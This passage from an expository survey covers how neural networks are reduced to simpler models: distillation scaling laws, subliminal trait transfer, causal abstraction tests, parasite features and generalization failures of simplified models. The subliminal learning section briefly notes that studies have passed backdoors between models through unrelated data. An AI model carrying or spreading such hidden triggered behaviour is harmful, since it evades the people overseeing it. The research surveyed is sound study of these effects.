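### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied how the results depend on model size and the amount of data. They trained teacher and student language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured cross-entropy loss on real text. This loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10.

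They fitted this formula for the student's loss:

L_S = L_T + g·(A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᶜ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N the number of parameters in the student, and D the number of tokens used for distillation. A, B, a, b and c are positive constants. More parameters or more tokens bring the student's loss closer to the teacher's. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only by changing the teacher's loss, so a large teacher and a small one with the same loss should produce equally good students.

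The factor g describes how hard the teacher is to imitate:

g = L_T^(−c₀)·(1 + (L_T/(d·L₀))^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

L₀ is the loss that the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of data, and c₀, c₁, d and f are further positive constants. As the teacher improves, L_T falls and g rises. The student's loss falls only if L_T falls by more than the other term rises. For example, if L_T falls from 2.4 to 2.2 while the other term grows from 0.3 to 0.6, the student's loss rises from 2.7 to 2.8, so the better teacher produces a worse student.

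Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that it depends on how well the teacher and the student can learn, not just on their sizes, which is why g contains the ratio of L_T to L₀.

The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it. But because its second term is always positive, it predicts a higher loss for every student than for its teacher, and some students in the experiments did better than their teachers.

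Loss is again a measure of accuracy, but Busbridge and colleagues also measured the divergence between the student's and the teacher's probabilities. This divergence rose with the teacher's ability in every case. The networks that people would most like to reduce are therefore probably the hardest to imitate. Even the smallest student had 143 million parameters, so none of the students is a description that a person could follow.

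### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on behaviour that doesn't appear in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the experiment in four steps:

1. Give a language model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. This is the teacher.
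2. Have the teacher answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. Train the student on these requests and answers, without the instruction.
4. Ask the student about the trait, for example what its favourite animal is.

Researchers remove any reference to a trait of the teacher, such as its favourite animal, from the teacher's answers before training the student on them. The student still names that animal more often than it did before training. The student is usually a copy of the model from which the teacher was made, so the experiments don't produce a smaller network. They matter for reduction because they test how far the outputs on one dataset determine behaviour elsewhere.

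A small linear network shows how this can happen. A hidden unit multiplies its input x by a weight w and feeds two outputs, n = 2wx for the numbers and p = 3wx for the preference. Teacher and student both start with w = 1. Training the teacher to have a stronger preference raises its w to 1.2. For x = 1, its n rises from 2 to 2.4 and its p from 3 to 3.6. Adjusting the student's w until its n is also 2.4 raises its w to 1.2 and its p to 3.6, although none of the student's training examples contained p.

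But a student that computes n and p with separate hidden units can match n perfectly while its p stays at 3. Both students fit the data equally well but behave differently on everything else, so the student's structure, not the data, determines which of these happens.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. They also argued on theoretical grounds that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly proposes that transfer requires the two models to share the internal structures that connect a preference to particular numbers.

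Shared starting weights are not strictly necessary, however. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, studied small networks with some outputs for handwritten digits and others for unrelated noise. They concluded that compatibility between the teacher's and student's output layers is what matters. Likewise, in the linear example, a student that starts at w = 0.5 also ends up at 1.2, as long as its outgoing weights are 2 and 3.

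Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this in language models with 160 million parameters. They compared students of a biased teacher with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median rise among those students:

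| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

By chance alone, rarely more than about 2% of the students in the last row would score above every control, so the effect there is real but very small. The strongest transfer between different models often required long training, which also made the students worse at predicting text.

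Tang and colleagues then trained students on the teacher's full probabilities instead of on numbers it had written. In that setting, teacher-student pairs made from the same model had no consistent advantage. The full probabilities cover animal names even where the text contains none. Removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer.

This condition on starting weights seems to conflict with a result from Stanton and colleagues. They started some students from the teacher's own initial random weights, and agreement was no higher, at 77.1% compared with 77.2%. The likely reason is that their teacher had moved a long way from those weights during training, whereas a language model with an instruction to love cats differs very little from the same model without it. Students that start from the model without the instruction are more like the students in Stanton and colleagues'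 experiments that began partway to the teacher's final weights.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a single direction in the model's activations accounts for most of the effect. The average shift that the instruction causes in the teacher's activations points in a similar direction to the average shift that training causes in the student's. When they removed the shift from the teacher before it wrote its numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. When they reset the student's activations along its own learned direction, more than half of the preference disappeared. One direction is therefore a fairly good reduced description of what the student learned, though not of the whole student.

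Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a way to train a large model using fewer computing resources by adding a low-rank matrix to each of its weight matrices. In one test, 8.9% of answers mentioned wolves before training. After training, the share was 1.0% with rank 2, 50.4% with rank 32 and 22.0% with rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and largely disappeared when the model's standard instructions differed between training and testing. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data*, replied that earlier comparisons had used one learning rate for every rank. With suitable settings, Feng found the effect at all ranks and when training all the weights. Tang and colleagues also found it without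 LoRA.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student often also becomes more likely to express traits related to the teacher's. The traits passed on can be more serious than a favourite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other studies have passed on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

Matching a larger network's outputs on a chosen dataset doesn't determine which of its behaviours the student preserves. The student can pick up behaviour that the dataset never shows and, as in the tests on CIFAR-100, miss behaviour that it does show. A reduced model made by distillation therefore needs its own tests on every kind of behaviour that someone wants to predict with it.

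### Students that people can read

The student can be a model other than a neural network, such as a formula, a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests, or a finite automaton, which moves between a fixed number of states as it reads symbols. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022), for example, considers a teacher's probabilities as training targets for simpler models that people can interpret. As Stanton and colleagues point out, such uses depend on high fidelity. If a tree often disagrees with the network, reading the tree doesn't explain the network's behaviour.

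The cost in fidelity is easy to calculate in a small case. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, which are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and answers "yes" when x + y is greater than 1. An ordinary decision tree can only compare one input at a time with a fixed number. It can imitate the network by dividing the range of x into equal strips and choosing the best cut-off for y in each. With n strips the tree has 2n final answers, or leaves, and disagrees with the network on a share 1/(4n) of inputs:

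| Strips | Leaves | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 95% |
| 25 | 50 | 99% |

The tree with two leaves is easy to read but gets a quarter of the inputs wrong. The tree with 50 leaves is faithful, but it makes a very simple rule hard to see. The formula x + y > 1 expresses that rule briefly and exactly. With 784 pixels as inputs, though, a formula of the same kind could have 784 different weights and would be no easier to read than the network.

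Automata have a similar limitation. Two states are enough to track whether a sequence of any length contains an odd number of ones. Checking whether brackets balance is harder because it requires counting how many are open. An automaton with a state for each count from 0 to 10, plus one for failure, agrees with a perfect bracket-checking network until the brackets are nested eleven deep, so its fidelity would be 100% on a test set of short sequences.

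How much accuracy a readable model loses therefore depends on whether its form suits the function it imitates, which is hard to know in advance for a large network.

### The same outputs by a different route

Even a student that agrees with its teacher on every test may work differently inside. Suppose the task is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A teacher and a student can both do this with two hidden ReLU units:

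teacher = ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1)

student = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

The two networks agree on all four input pairs made of zeros and ones, but the teacher's units count how many inputs are on, while the student's units compare the two inputs. Switching off the teacher's second unit changes only its output for (1, 1), from 0 to 2, while switching off the student's second unit changes only its output for (0, 1), from 1 to 0. No unit in the student corresponds to a unit in the teacher. The networks also disagree on some other input pairs, such as (0.5, 0.5), for which the teacher outputs 1 and the student outputs 0.

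The distillation loss depends only on outputs, so it does not train the student to compute them the way the teacher does. In the jet-tagging study, two students with different architectures made almost the same predictions after learning from the same teacher. Their agreement alone does not show that they compute those predictions in the same way.

Researchers can also constrain the student's internal workings or how its outputs change with its input. *What Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* defines a mechanism as a kind of input change that does not affect a network's answer, and tests whether the student shares the teacher's mechanisms. One of its two more promising methods trains the student to match the teacher's Jacobian, the rates at which each output changes with each input. Neither method transferred the mechanisms perfectly.

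A Jacobian describes only how a network's outputs depend on its inputs, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways have the same Jacobian. A distilled student may therefore predict its teacher's answers well, but before treating one of its units as standing for some part of the teacher, researchers have to change the internals of both networks and compare the effects.

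## Experiments that change the network from inside

A reduced model can predict every output of a network and still wrongly predict the effect of changing a single unit, as with the pairs of units that Prabhakar's method merges. Anyone who wants to control the network therefore needs a stronger test than matching outputs.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that researchers already have every low-level causal fact about an artificial network, because they have its weights and activation functions. They lack a simpler account that people can follow and that still reflects the network's internal workings. The theory of causal abstraction defines when a small model provides such an account.

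### Matching interventions, matching effects

The small model has a few variables, each with a rule that computes it from others. An alignment assigns to each variable a group of units, or a direction across many units, and a function that turns their activations into a value of the variable. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(Nᵢ(x)) = Mⱼ(τ(x))

Here Nᵢ is the network under an intervention i, Mⱼ is the small model under the corresponding intervention j, and τ uses the alignment to translate from the network to the small model. This is the two-route test with an intervention added. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the small model.

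Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural small model has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for the second pair, and an output that compares them. In their hand-built network, the first pair feeds two units:

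h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Together they correspond to the first variable, which is "same" when the two activations are equal. On ordinary inputs, they are equal only if both are zero.

An experimenter can set both units to 5, a state that no input produces because one of the two is always off. The alignment maps this state to "same" because the units are equal, but the later layers use their sum, now 10, and treat the pair as different. Researchers therefore usually test a small model with values that the network reaches by itself.

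### Swapping a value between two runs

An interchange intervention takes the value from another input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the small model claims that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. We can test this in three steps:

1. Run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations that supposedly carry S. According to the small model, S is 9.
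2. Run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
3. Compare the output with the small model's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. The table gives the output for several things that the swapped activations might really carry, with this source and with another:

| What the swapped part carries | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 6, 9) |
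|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

The second source can be used to distinguish between the three partial sums, but the first can't, because each number in the first is 3 larger than the corresponding base number.

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the share of predictions that hold, known as interchange intervention accuracy. In practice, even a part that does nothing scores above zero. If all three numbers lie between 1 and 10, for example, about 6.7% of random pairs have the same a + b. The small model predicts no change for these pairs, so the prediction holds even when the swapped part does nothing. When the answer is yes or no, chance alone gives an accuracy of about 50%.

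### Searching for directions

The test also fails if someone looks for a variable in the wrong place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. If each input is either 0 or 1, this happens only when both inputs are 1. The small model has one variable for each input and outputs "true" if both are true.

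Suppose we align the first variable with h₁ and use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The small model predicts "true". In the network, h₁ takes the value 0.60 from the source and h₂ keeps its value of 0.94 from the base. These add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

But these weights rotate the two inputs by 20°. Rotating back gives the coordinate 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, which always equals x₁. If we swap this coordinate instead, the two activations become 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The small model was right, but its variables correspond to directions in the space of activations rather than to individual units.

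In a larger network, nobody knows the rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it with a method called distributed alignment search. The researcher proposes a small model and chooses a layer and a number of dimensions for each of its variables. The method rotates the activations of the base and source runs, copies the chosen coordinates from the source run into the base run, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference between the network's output and the small model's prediction, while the network's weights stay fixed.

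On hierarchical equality, this search found an alignment with 100% interchange intervention accuracy in a trained network, where searches restricted to groups of units had found no exact alignment. The method also reached 100% on a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. In that case, the small model's inner variable was the relation between the two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal".

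The accuracy scores were perfect for both networks, so they didn't reveal that only the equality network had replaced the objects with the relation between them. In the language model, the activations that carried the supposed relation split into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The corresponding activations in the equality network couldn't be split into the separate objects.

### Several small models for one network

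Perfect scores are rare, and a score of 70% is hard to interpret. The small model could be mostly correct about how the network works, or it could be quite wrong and still get most answers right.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. They tested seven small models on each layer. Three had a variable for a single number, three for the sum of two numbers, and one for the whole sum.

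The three numbers were still separate up to layer 4, and only the whole sum was left by layer 11. In the layers between, no partial sum scored 100%. The best was a + b, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can use a when it processes b but can't yet use c. The model with the whole sum scored 100% in every layer, but this is trivial because it shows only that the layer somehow determines the answer.

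Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the network is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs. They therefore combined several small models, each covering some of the inputs. For each small model, they recorded which pairs of inputs passed the interchange test. They then collected as many inputs as they could, starting with those that passed most often, while keeping the average accuracy above a chosen threshold. They assigned the largest set of inputs to its model and repeated the procedure with the rest. Any inputs left over went to the trivial model.

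This makes it possible to measure the trade-off between coverage, the share of inputs that a nontrivial model explains, and faithfulness, the interchange intervention accuracy on those inputs. In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated short logical expressions such as "not (x and not y)", with 64 possible inputs. At 100% faithfulness, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination of models covered 75% and another covered 88%.

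This gain makes the description longer. A combined model has to list the inputs that belong to each part, and the procedure builds this list from the test results without producing a rule for it. The alignment is also long. Each variable occupied up to 256 dimensions among several thousand activations, so the map for a single sum contains about a million numbers. The small model is easy to read, but the size of the description has to include the map, as it does for the linear network of 5,000 units.

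### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Distributed alignment search can only test an algorithm that someone has already thought of. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, instead tried to build the parts of the description from the network's activations. Its researchers trained a form of sparse dictionary to do the work of the feed-forward layers. The resulting replacement model has features in place of the original units. When it ran on its own, its most likely next token matched the original model's in about half of cases.

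That is too low for a general reduction, so the researchers turned to single prompts. For each prompt, they copied the attention patterns from the original model and added a correction for everything the features missed. The outputs then match exactly, but only because of the corrections. An attribution graph shows which features influenced one another and the output on that prompt. The corrections appear in it as unexplained error nodes. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't show why the model combined information from certain words. Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried.

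Each graph reduces the network for only one prompt. Its features are much easier to name than units, but nobody can work out an overall algorithm from a collection of these graphs.

A circuit is the set of parts in a network that carries out a particular task. Circuit condensation, proposed in a paper from August 2026, retrains the network so that its circuits shrink. This could make the description much shorter, but it would describe the retrained network instead of the original. For example, GPT-2's seventh layer appears to hold different partial sums for different inputs. If retraining made it always compute a + b first, the small model with S = a + b would be exactly right about the new network but no more accurate about the old one than before.

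A condensed circuit can still suggest what to look for in the original network. To show that the original works the same way, researchers would have to find the same variables there and repeat the interchange interventions. If they can use the retrained network instead, they hardly need to show this, because the description only has to be true of the network they use.

### When every algorithm fits every network

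Rotations are a narrow class of maps, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any such limit the test becomes empty. If an alignment may use any reversible function of a layer's activations, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, given a few further conditions:

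- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as they do for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The addition example shows roughly why. Every input produces its own pattern of activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) from their patterns, compute that swapping S should give 12, and supply activations that make the network output 12. The correct result is then no evidence of how the network adds, because the map did the addition.

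Experiments showed that such maps can also be learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues returned to the hierarchical equality task and used a reversible neural network as the map. With rotations, accuracy had dropped substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the variables were. With the more powerful reversible network, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The same kind of map also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

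Later experiments used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which had to finish sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear, and uses it to choose between them. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the algorithm could be aligned with them too. The alignment was perfect with randomly initialised models of every size. These networks don't even meet the theorem's requirement that the network solve the task.

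The problem has limits in practice. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the map's training data, so the map had learned something about particular names. One algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first object and then computes the answer, stayed at about 50% with every map. A suitable map exists according to the theorem, but the reversible network was probably too small to learn it.

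### Which maps to allow

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They argue that a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives perfect control in principle over everything the algorithm describes. But a good explanation should usually also predict what the network will do in new situations, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. On this view, no single class of maps is correct, because the right restriction depends on what the explanation is for.

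Their own example shows how little the minimal sense requires. A circuit for hierarchical equality computes the final answer in one step from all four objects. It also computes whether the first pair matches, but never uses the result. The final answer and this unused value together determine whether the second pair matches, because it matches exactly when the two values agree. The two-step algorithm is therefore a causal abstraction of this circuit, if we allow a suitable map. But to set the first variable to "same", we have to rewrite the rule for the final answer so that it depends only on the second pair. This intervention replaces part of the computation, whereas an ordinary one only changes a value.

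They also stress how hard it was for Sutter, Minder and colleagues to learn the required maps. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but the maps for the other two equality algorithms and for the sentences about names were close to perfect.

Researchers usually restrict the maps to linear ones, and some evidence supports this. In the largest language model tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. A test is more useful if it gives a high score only after the network has learned something. Sutter, Minder and colleagues shared this intuition but couldn't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can partly learn the task themselves.

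Linear maps may also miss real structure. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the direction of the activations stored each symbol while their magnitude stored its position, so no rotation separates the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no similar case in a pretrained large language model.

### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

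Linear maps can also produce false positives, which is a more serious problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with grammar. In English, the verb agrees with the subject's number ("the key is", "the keys are") but not its gender. Yet a linear map can make gender appear to control the verb.

A simple version has two activations. The first, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and no later layer uses it. The second, n, determines the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. All subjects are singular, and n is −1 for each.

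We can also describe the same state by g and r = n − g, a reversible linear change of coordinates because n = r + g. For "the man", g is −1 and r is 0. Inserting g = 1 from "the woman" while leaving r at 0 gives n = 1, and the verb becomes plural. Inserting g = −1 into "the woman", where r is −2, gives n = −3, and the verb stays singular. Gender now seems to control number, although the network never uses gender for this purpose. This happens because the new coordinates combine a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

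Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They proved that linear maps can produce one whenever the two directions exist and separate the inputs and outputs clearly enough. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. They also found the gender rule in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, by adding a two-dimensional linear map to the usual rotation.

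A false account of addition is harder to spot than the false gender rule, which the model doesn't follow on ordinary sentences. Schoolchildren add two-digit numbers by adding the last digits, carrying a one if necessary, and then adding the first digits. An existing benchmark had proposed that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, might use the same method. Rotations had failed to find a variable for the carried one, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues used the slightly more flexible map and found a variable that passed the test. In this test, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64, which requires a carry, with its value from 18 + 11, which doesn't, should change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

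Many prompts were then moved to points across the two-dimensional space identified using the map. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while the diagonal at right angles to it determined whether the answer went up or down by ten. In subject–verb agreement, a comparison task where the model does use the feature, the same direction both separated the cases and determined the answer.

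Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that deleting the whole two-dimensional space barely affected addition. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after deleting random two-dimensional spaces. The drop is slightly larger than the random deletions typically caused (they varied by about 0.13 points), so the space may contribute a little to addition. They also acknowledge that language models can compensate for missing parts. But they could use the same carry direction to change answers by amounts other than ten, which makes no sense if it represents a carried one.

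### More than one explanation can pass

Even when a small model's variables are genuine, a different set may fit the network equally well. If three units hold a, b and c, and the output is their sum, one small model could compute a + b first and another could compute b + c first. Take the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 6, 9). Replacing the base's value along the a + b direction with the source's changes the units to (4.5, 5.5, 3) and the output to 13, as the first model predicts. Doing the same along the b + c direction gives (1, 7, 8) and an output of 16, as the second model predicts. Both models pass this test for every pair of inputs, using only a rotation, even though the network computes neither partial sum before the output.

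Both models predict correctly here, so a perfect score doesn't show that the network adds in that order. The check that Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied to the relation between words helps. We can still swap a on its own, which gives (4, 2, 3) and an output of 9, so the network hasn't yet merged a and b. This swap would be impossible in a network that kept only their sum.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that many algorithms can fit the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even a single causal model can align with the same network in several ways. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under corresponding interventions doesn't establish where in the network a variable is. Because a single score of 100% doesn't rule out rival algorithms or locations, an explanation of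 this kind should name the alternatives that researchers tested and ruled out.

### Choosing an intervention from the reduced model

The false explanation of carrying can be used to change Llama 3.1 8B's answer from 91 to 81, but it is misleading about anything earlier in the network. Suppose the model sometimes failed to carry, and someone tried to correct this by improving the direction that separates sums with and without a carry. If the model doesn't use that direction, its answers would stay the same. Pushing on the direction that shifts answers by ten would still work, but that doesn't require a theory of carrying.

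Anthropic's attribution graphs provide a more convincing case. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph for this prompt contains a path from Dallas to features for Texas and then to Austin. If that is right, replacing the Texas features with those of another state should change the answer to that state's capital. The researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, taken from a different prompt. The answer changed to "Sacramento". Other replacements worked similarly, so the graph correctly predicts the effect of the state features, at least for questions like this one.

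These tests check whether the intended answer appears on the chosen prompt. Someone who wants to control a model in use also needs to know how strong the intervention must be and what else it changes, and the tests provide little evidence about either.

The control a reduced model offers also depends on how reliable its predictions have to be. On the logic task with GPT-2, Pîslar and colleagues could cover all 64 inputs with any of their small models if they accepted 80% faithfulness, which allows up to one intervention in five to have an effect that the small model doesn't predict. When they required every prediction to hold, the best combination they report left about eight inputs to the trivial model, which has no intermediate step to change.

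## Tests on inputs unlike those used to build the reduction

Most ways of reducing a network rely on a sample of inputs. The sample determines which units look alike, which directions in the activations vary most, and which interventions researchers try. A reduced model may match the original on inputs like those in the sample but behave differently on others. Those other inputs are often the important ones, because nobody has yet seen what the network does with them.

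### A network that matches brackets

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) is an early, direct test of whether simplified versions of small networks still behave like the originals on new kinds of input. The main network is a two-layer transformer that predicts the next bracket in a string. There are 20 types of bracket, and the most recently opened bracket must close first. After "([]{", for example, the only possible closing bracket is "}". The nesting depth is the number of brackets still open, which is two in this example. The 200,000 training strings have a maximum depth of 10.

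To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It appears to do this in two steps. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position. The second layer compares the query, a list of 32 numbers for the current position, with the key, a list of the same length for each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position gets and the more it influences the prediction.

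Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions along which the queries and keys vary most, using singular value decomposition.
- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters with k-means and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the single best-matching position.

The first two methods use queries and keys from 1,000 training strings, while the third needs no data.

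The test strings were of three kinds. A seen structure has the same order of opening and closing brackets as some training string but different types, as with "([])" and "{()}". An unseen structure is a new arrangement that goes no deeper than the training strings. The third set contains deeper strings, with depths of up to 20. The accuracies in the table are for closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening bracket:

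| Test strings | Original's accuracy | Few directions or clusters | All attention on one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | about 100% | close match | close match |
| Unseen structures | nearly 100% | clearly worse match | close match |
| Greater depth | about 75% | clearly worse match | slightly more accurate than the original |

With four of the 32 directions, the reduced model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on seen structures. On unseen structures, the original still got almost everything right, but the reduced model's predictions differed from the original's much more often. The queries and keys in the reduced model mainly preserved coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, so its attention tended to fall an even number of positions away from the right bracket. A version with eight directions made mistakes similar to the original's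 at shallow depths, but it also did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

Putting all the attention on one position made the reduced model more accurate than the original on deep strings. Suppose the correct bracket is round and gets 40% of the attention, while three square brackets get 20% each. The square brackets together outweigh the round one, so the original may predict a square bracket. The reduced model attends only to the round bracket and predicts correctly. Anyone relying on it would overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting, whereas the other two reduced models would lead them to underestimate it.

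### Predicting the next character of code

The same study includes a more practical task, predicting the next character of a computer program. Friedman and colleagues trained a network with four layers, each with four attention heads (separate attention calculations), on Java functions with a nesting depth of at most three. They then simplified one head at a time by keeping only some directions of its queries and keys. Among the characters the original network predicted correctly, they counted how often the simplified network made the same prediction.

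Agreement was consistently lower for JavaScript, PHP and Go than for Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no discernible difference, perhaps because the surrounding text in real code also helps to predict which bracket comes next.

The gap was larger for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function than for spaces and Java's reserved words. Reducing one especially sensitive head to 16 directions lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for other languages. This head seems to be part of an induction head mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Copying requires attention to exactly the right place, whereas a space can be predicted from many nearby clues.

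In another task, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. A new verb produced no gap and longer sequences produced only a small one, so the size of the gap depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. All of these networks are tiny compared with today's language models. Friedman and colleagues also simplified only one component at a time, and they suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could have larger effects.

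### A direction that hardly varies

Friedman and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. The sample may lack some variation that matters on new inputs, or that variation may be present but so weak that the reduction discards it.

Both can happen in a network with two internal numbers, u and v, that answers "yes" if u + 5v is greater than 0. On familiar inputs, u is 3 or −3 and v is 0.1 or −0.1, with all four combinations equally common. The number u then accounts for 99.9% of the variance. A reduced model that drops v and answers "yes" if u is positive is right every time, but it can fail on new inputs:

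| Input | u | v | u + 5v | Original | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3 | −0.1 | 2.5 | yes | yes |
| Familiar | −3 | 0.1 | −2.5 | no | no |
| New, with a large v | 3 | −5 | −22 | no | yes |
| New, with a small u | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | no | yes |

In the third row, the value of v is far outside the sampled range. If v were often 5 or −5 in a new sample, it would vary a great deal, so the method would keep it.

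In the fourth row, v is no larger than before, but u is too small to determine the answer. More data may not help, because even in a sample made up entirely of such inputs, with u at 0.2 or −0.2 and v at 0.1 or −0.1, u accounts for 80% of the variance. A method that keeps one direction would still drop v, and the reduced model would be wrong half the time.

The single number u + 5v gives the right answer for every input. Ranking directions by variance misses it, because variance measures how much values vary along a direction, not how much the output depends on that direction. For linear systems, balanced truncation avoids this problem by measuring both.

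### Three features of a simulated neuron

One way to avoid such failures is to state in advance which inputs a reduction covers. A group of neuroscientists did this for detailed simulations of single neurons in the rat cortex, each with thousands of compartments and synapses. They looked for the smallest set of features that predicts when a neuron fires after something touches an anaesthetised rat's whisker.

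The reduced model needs only three features: how far the active synapses are from the cell body, how recently they were active, and whether the neuron has just fired. It adds up the active synapses, weighted by distance and time, subtracts a penalty if the neuron fired recently, and converts the result into a probability. The neuroscientists report 97% accuracy. The same kind of formula worked for seven simulated neurons with very different shapes and electrical properties.

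This result applies only to passive touch under anaesthesia. When a rat moves its whiskers itself, the model needs additional features. The 97% would also be less impressive if the neuron rarely fired. If it fired in only 3% of time steps, a model that never predicted a spike would be right 97% of the time.

The range of inputs to a language model is much harder to specify. "English text from the web" covers an enormous variety, and two samples of it may differ in ways that nobody has thought to measure.

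### Dictionaries and probes in larger models

For large language models, fidelity can be low even on familiar text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the activations in one layer of Llama-3-8B with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers as usual. On ordinary web text, the most likely next token matched the original model's 67% of the time with layer 30 replaced, 36% with layer 20 and less than 1% with layer 4. They kept only the 64 strongest features, which may not be the rule used to train these autoencoders, so the lowest figures may exaggerate the problem.

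Most tests on unfamiliar inputs use probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a network's activations, such as whether a text mentions a living room. Because it predicts this property instead of the network's output, it tests only whether the activations still represent the property in the same way on new inputs.

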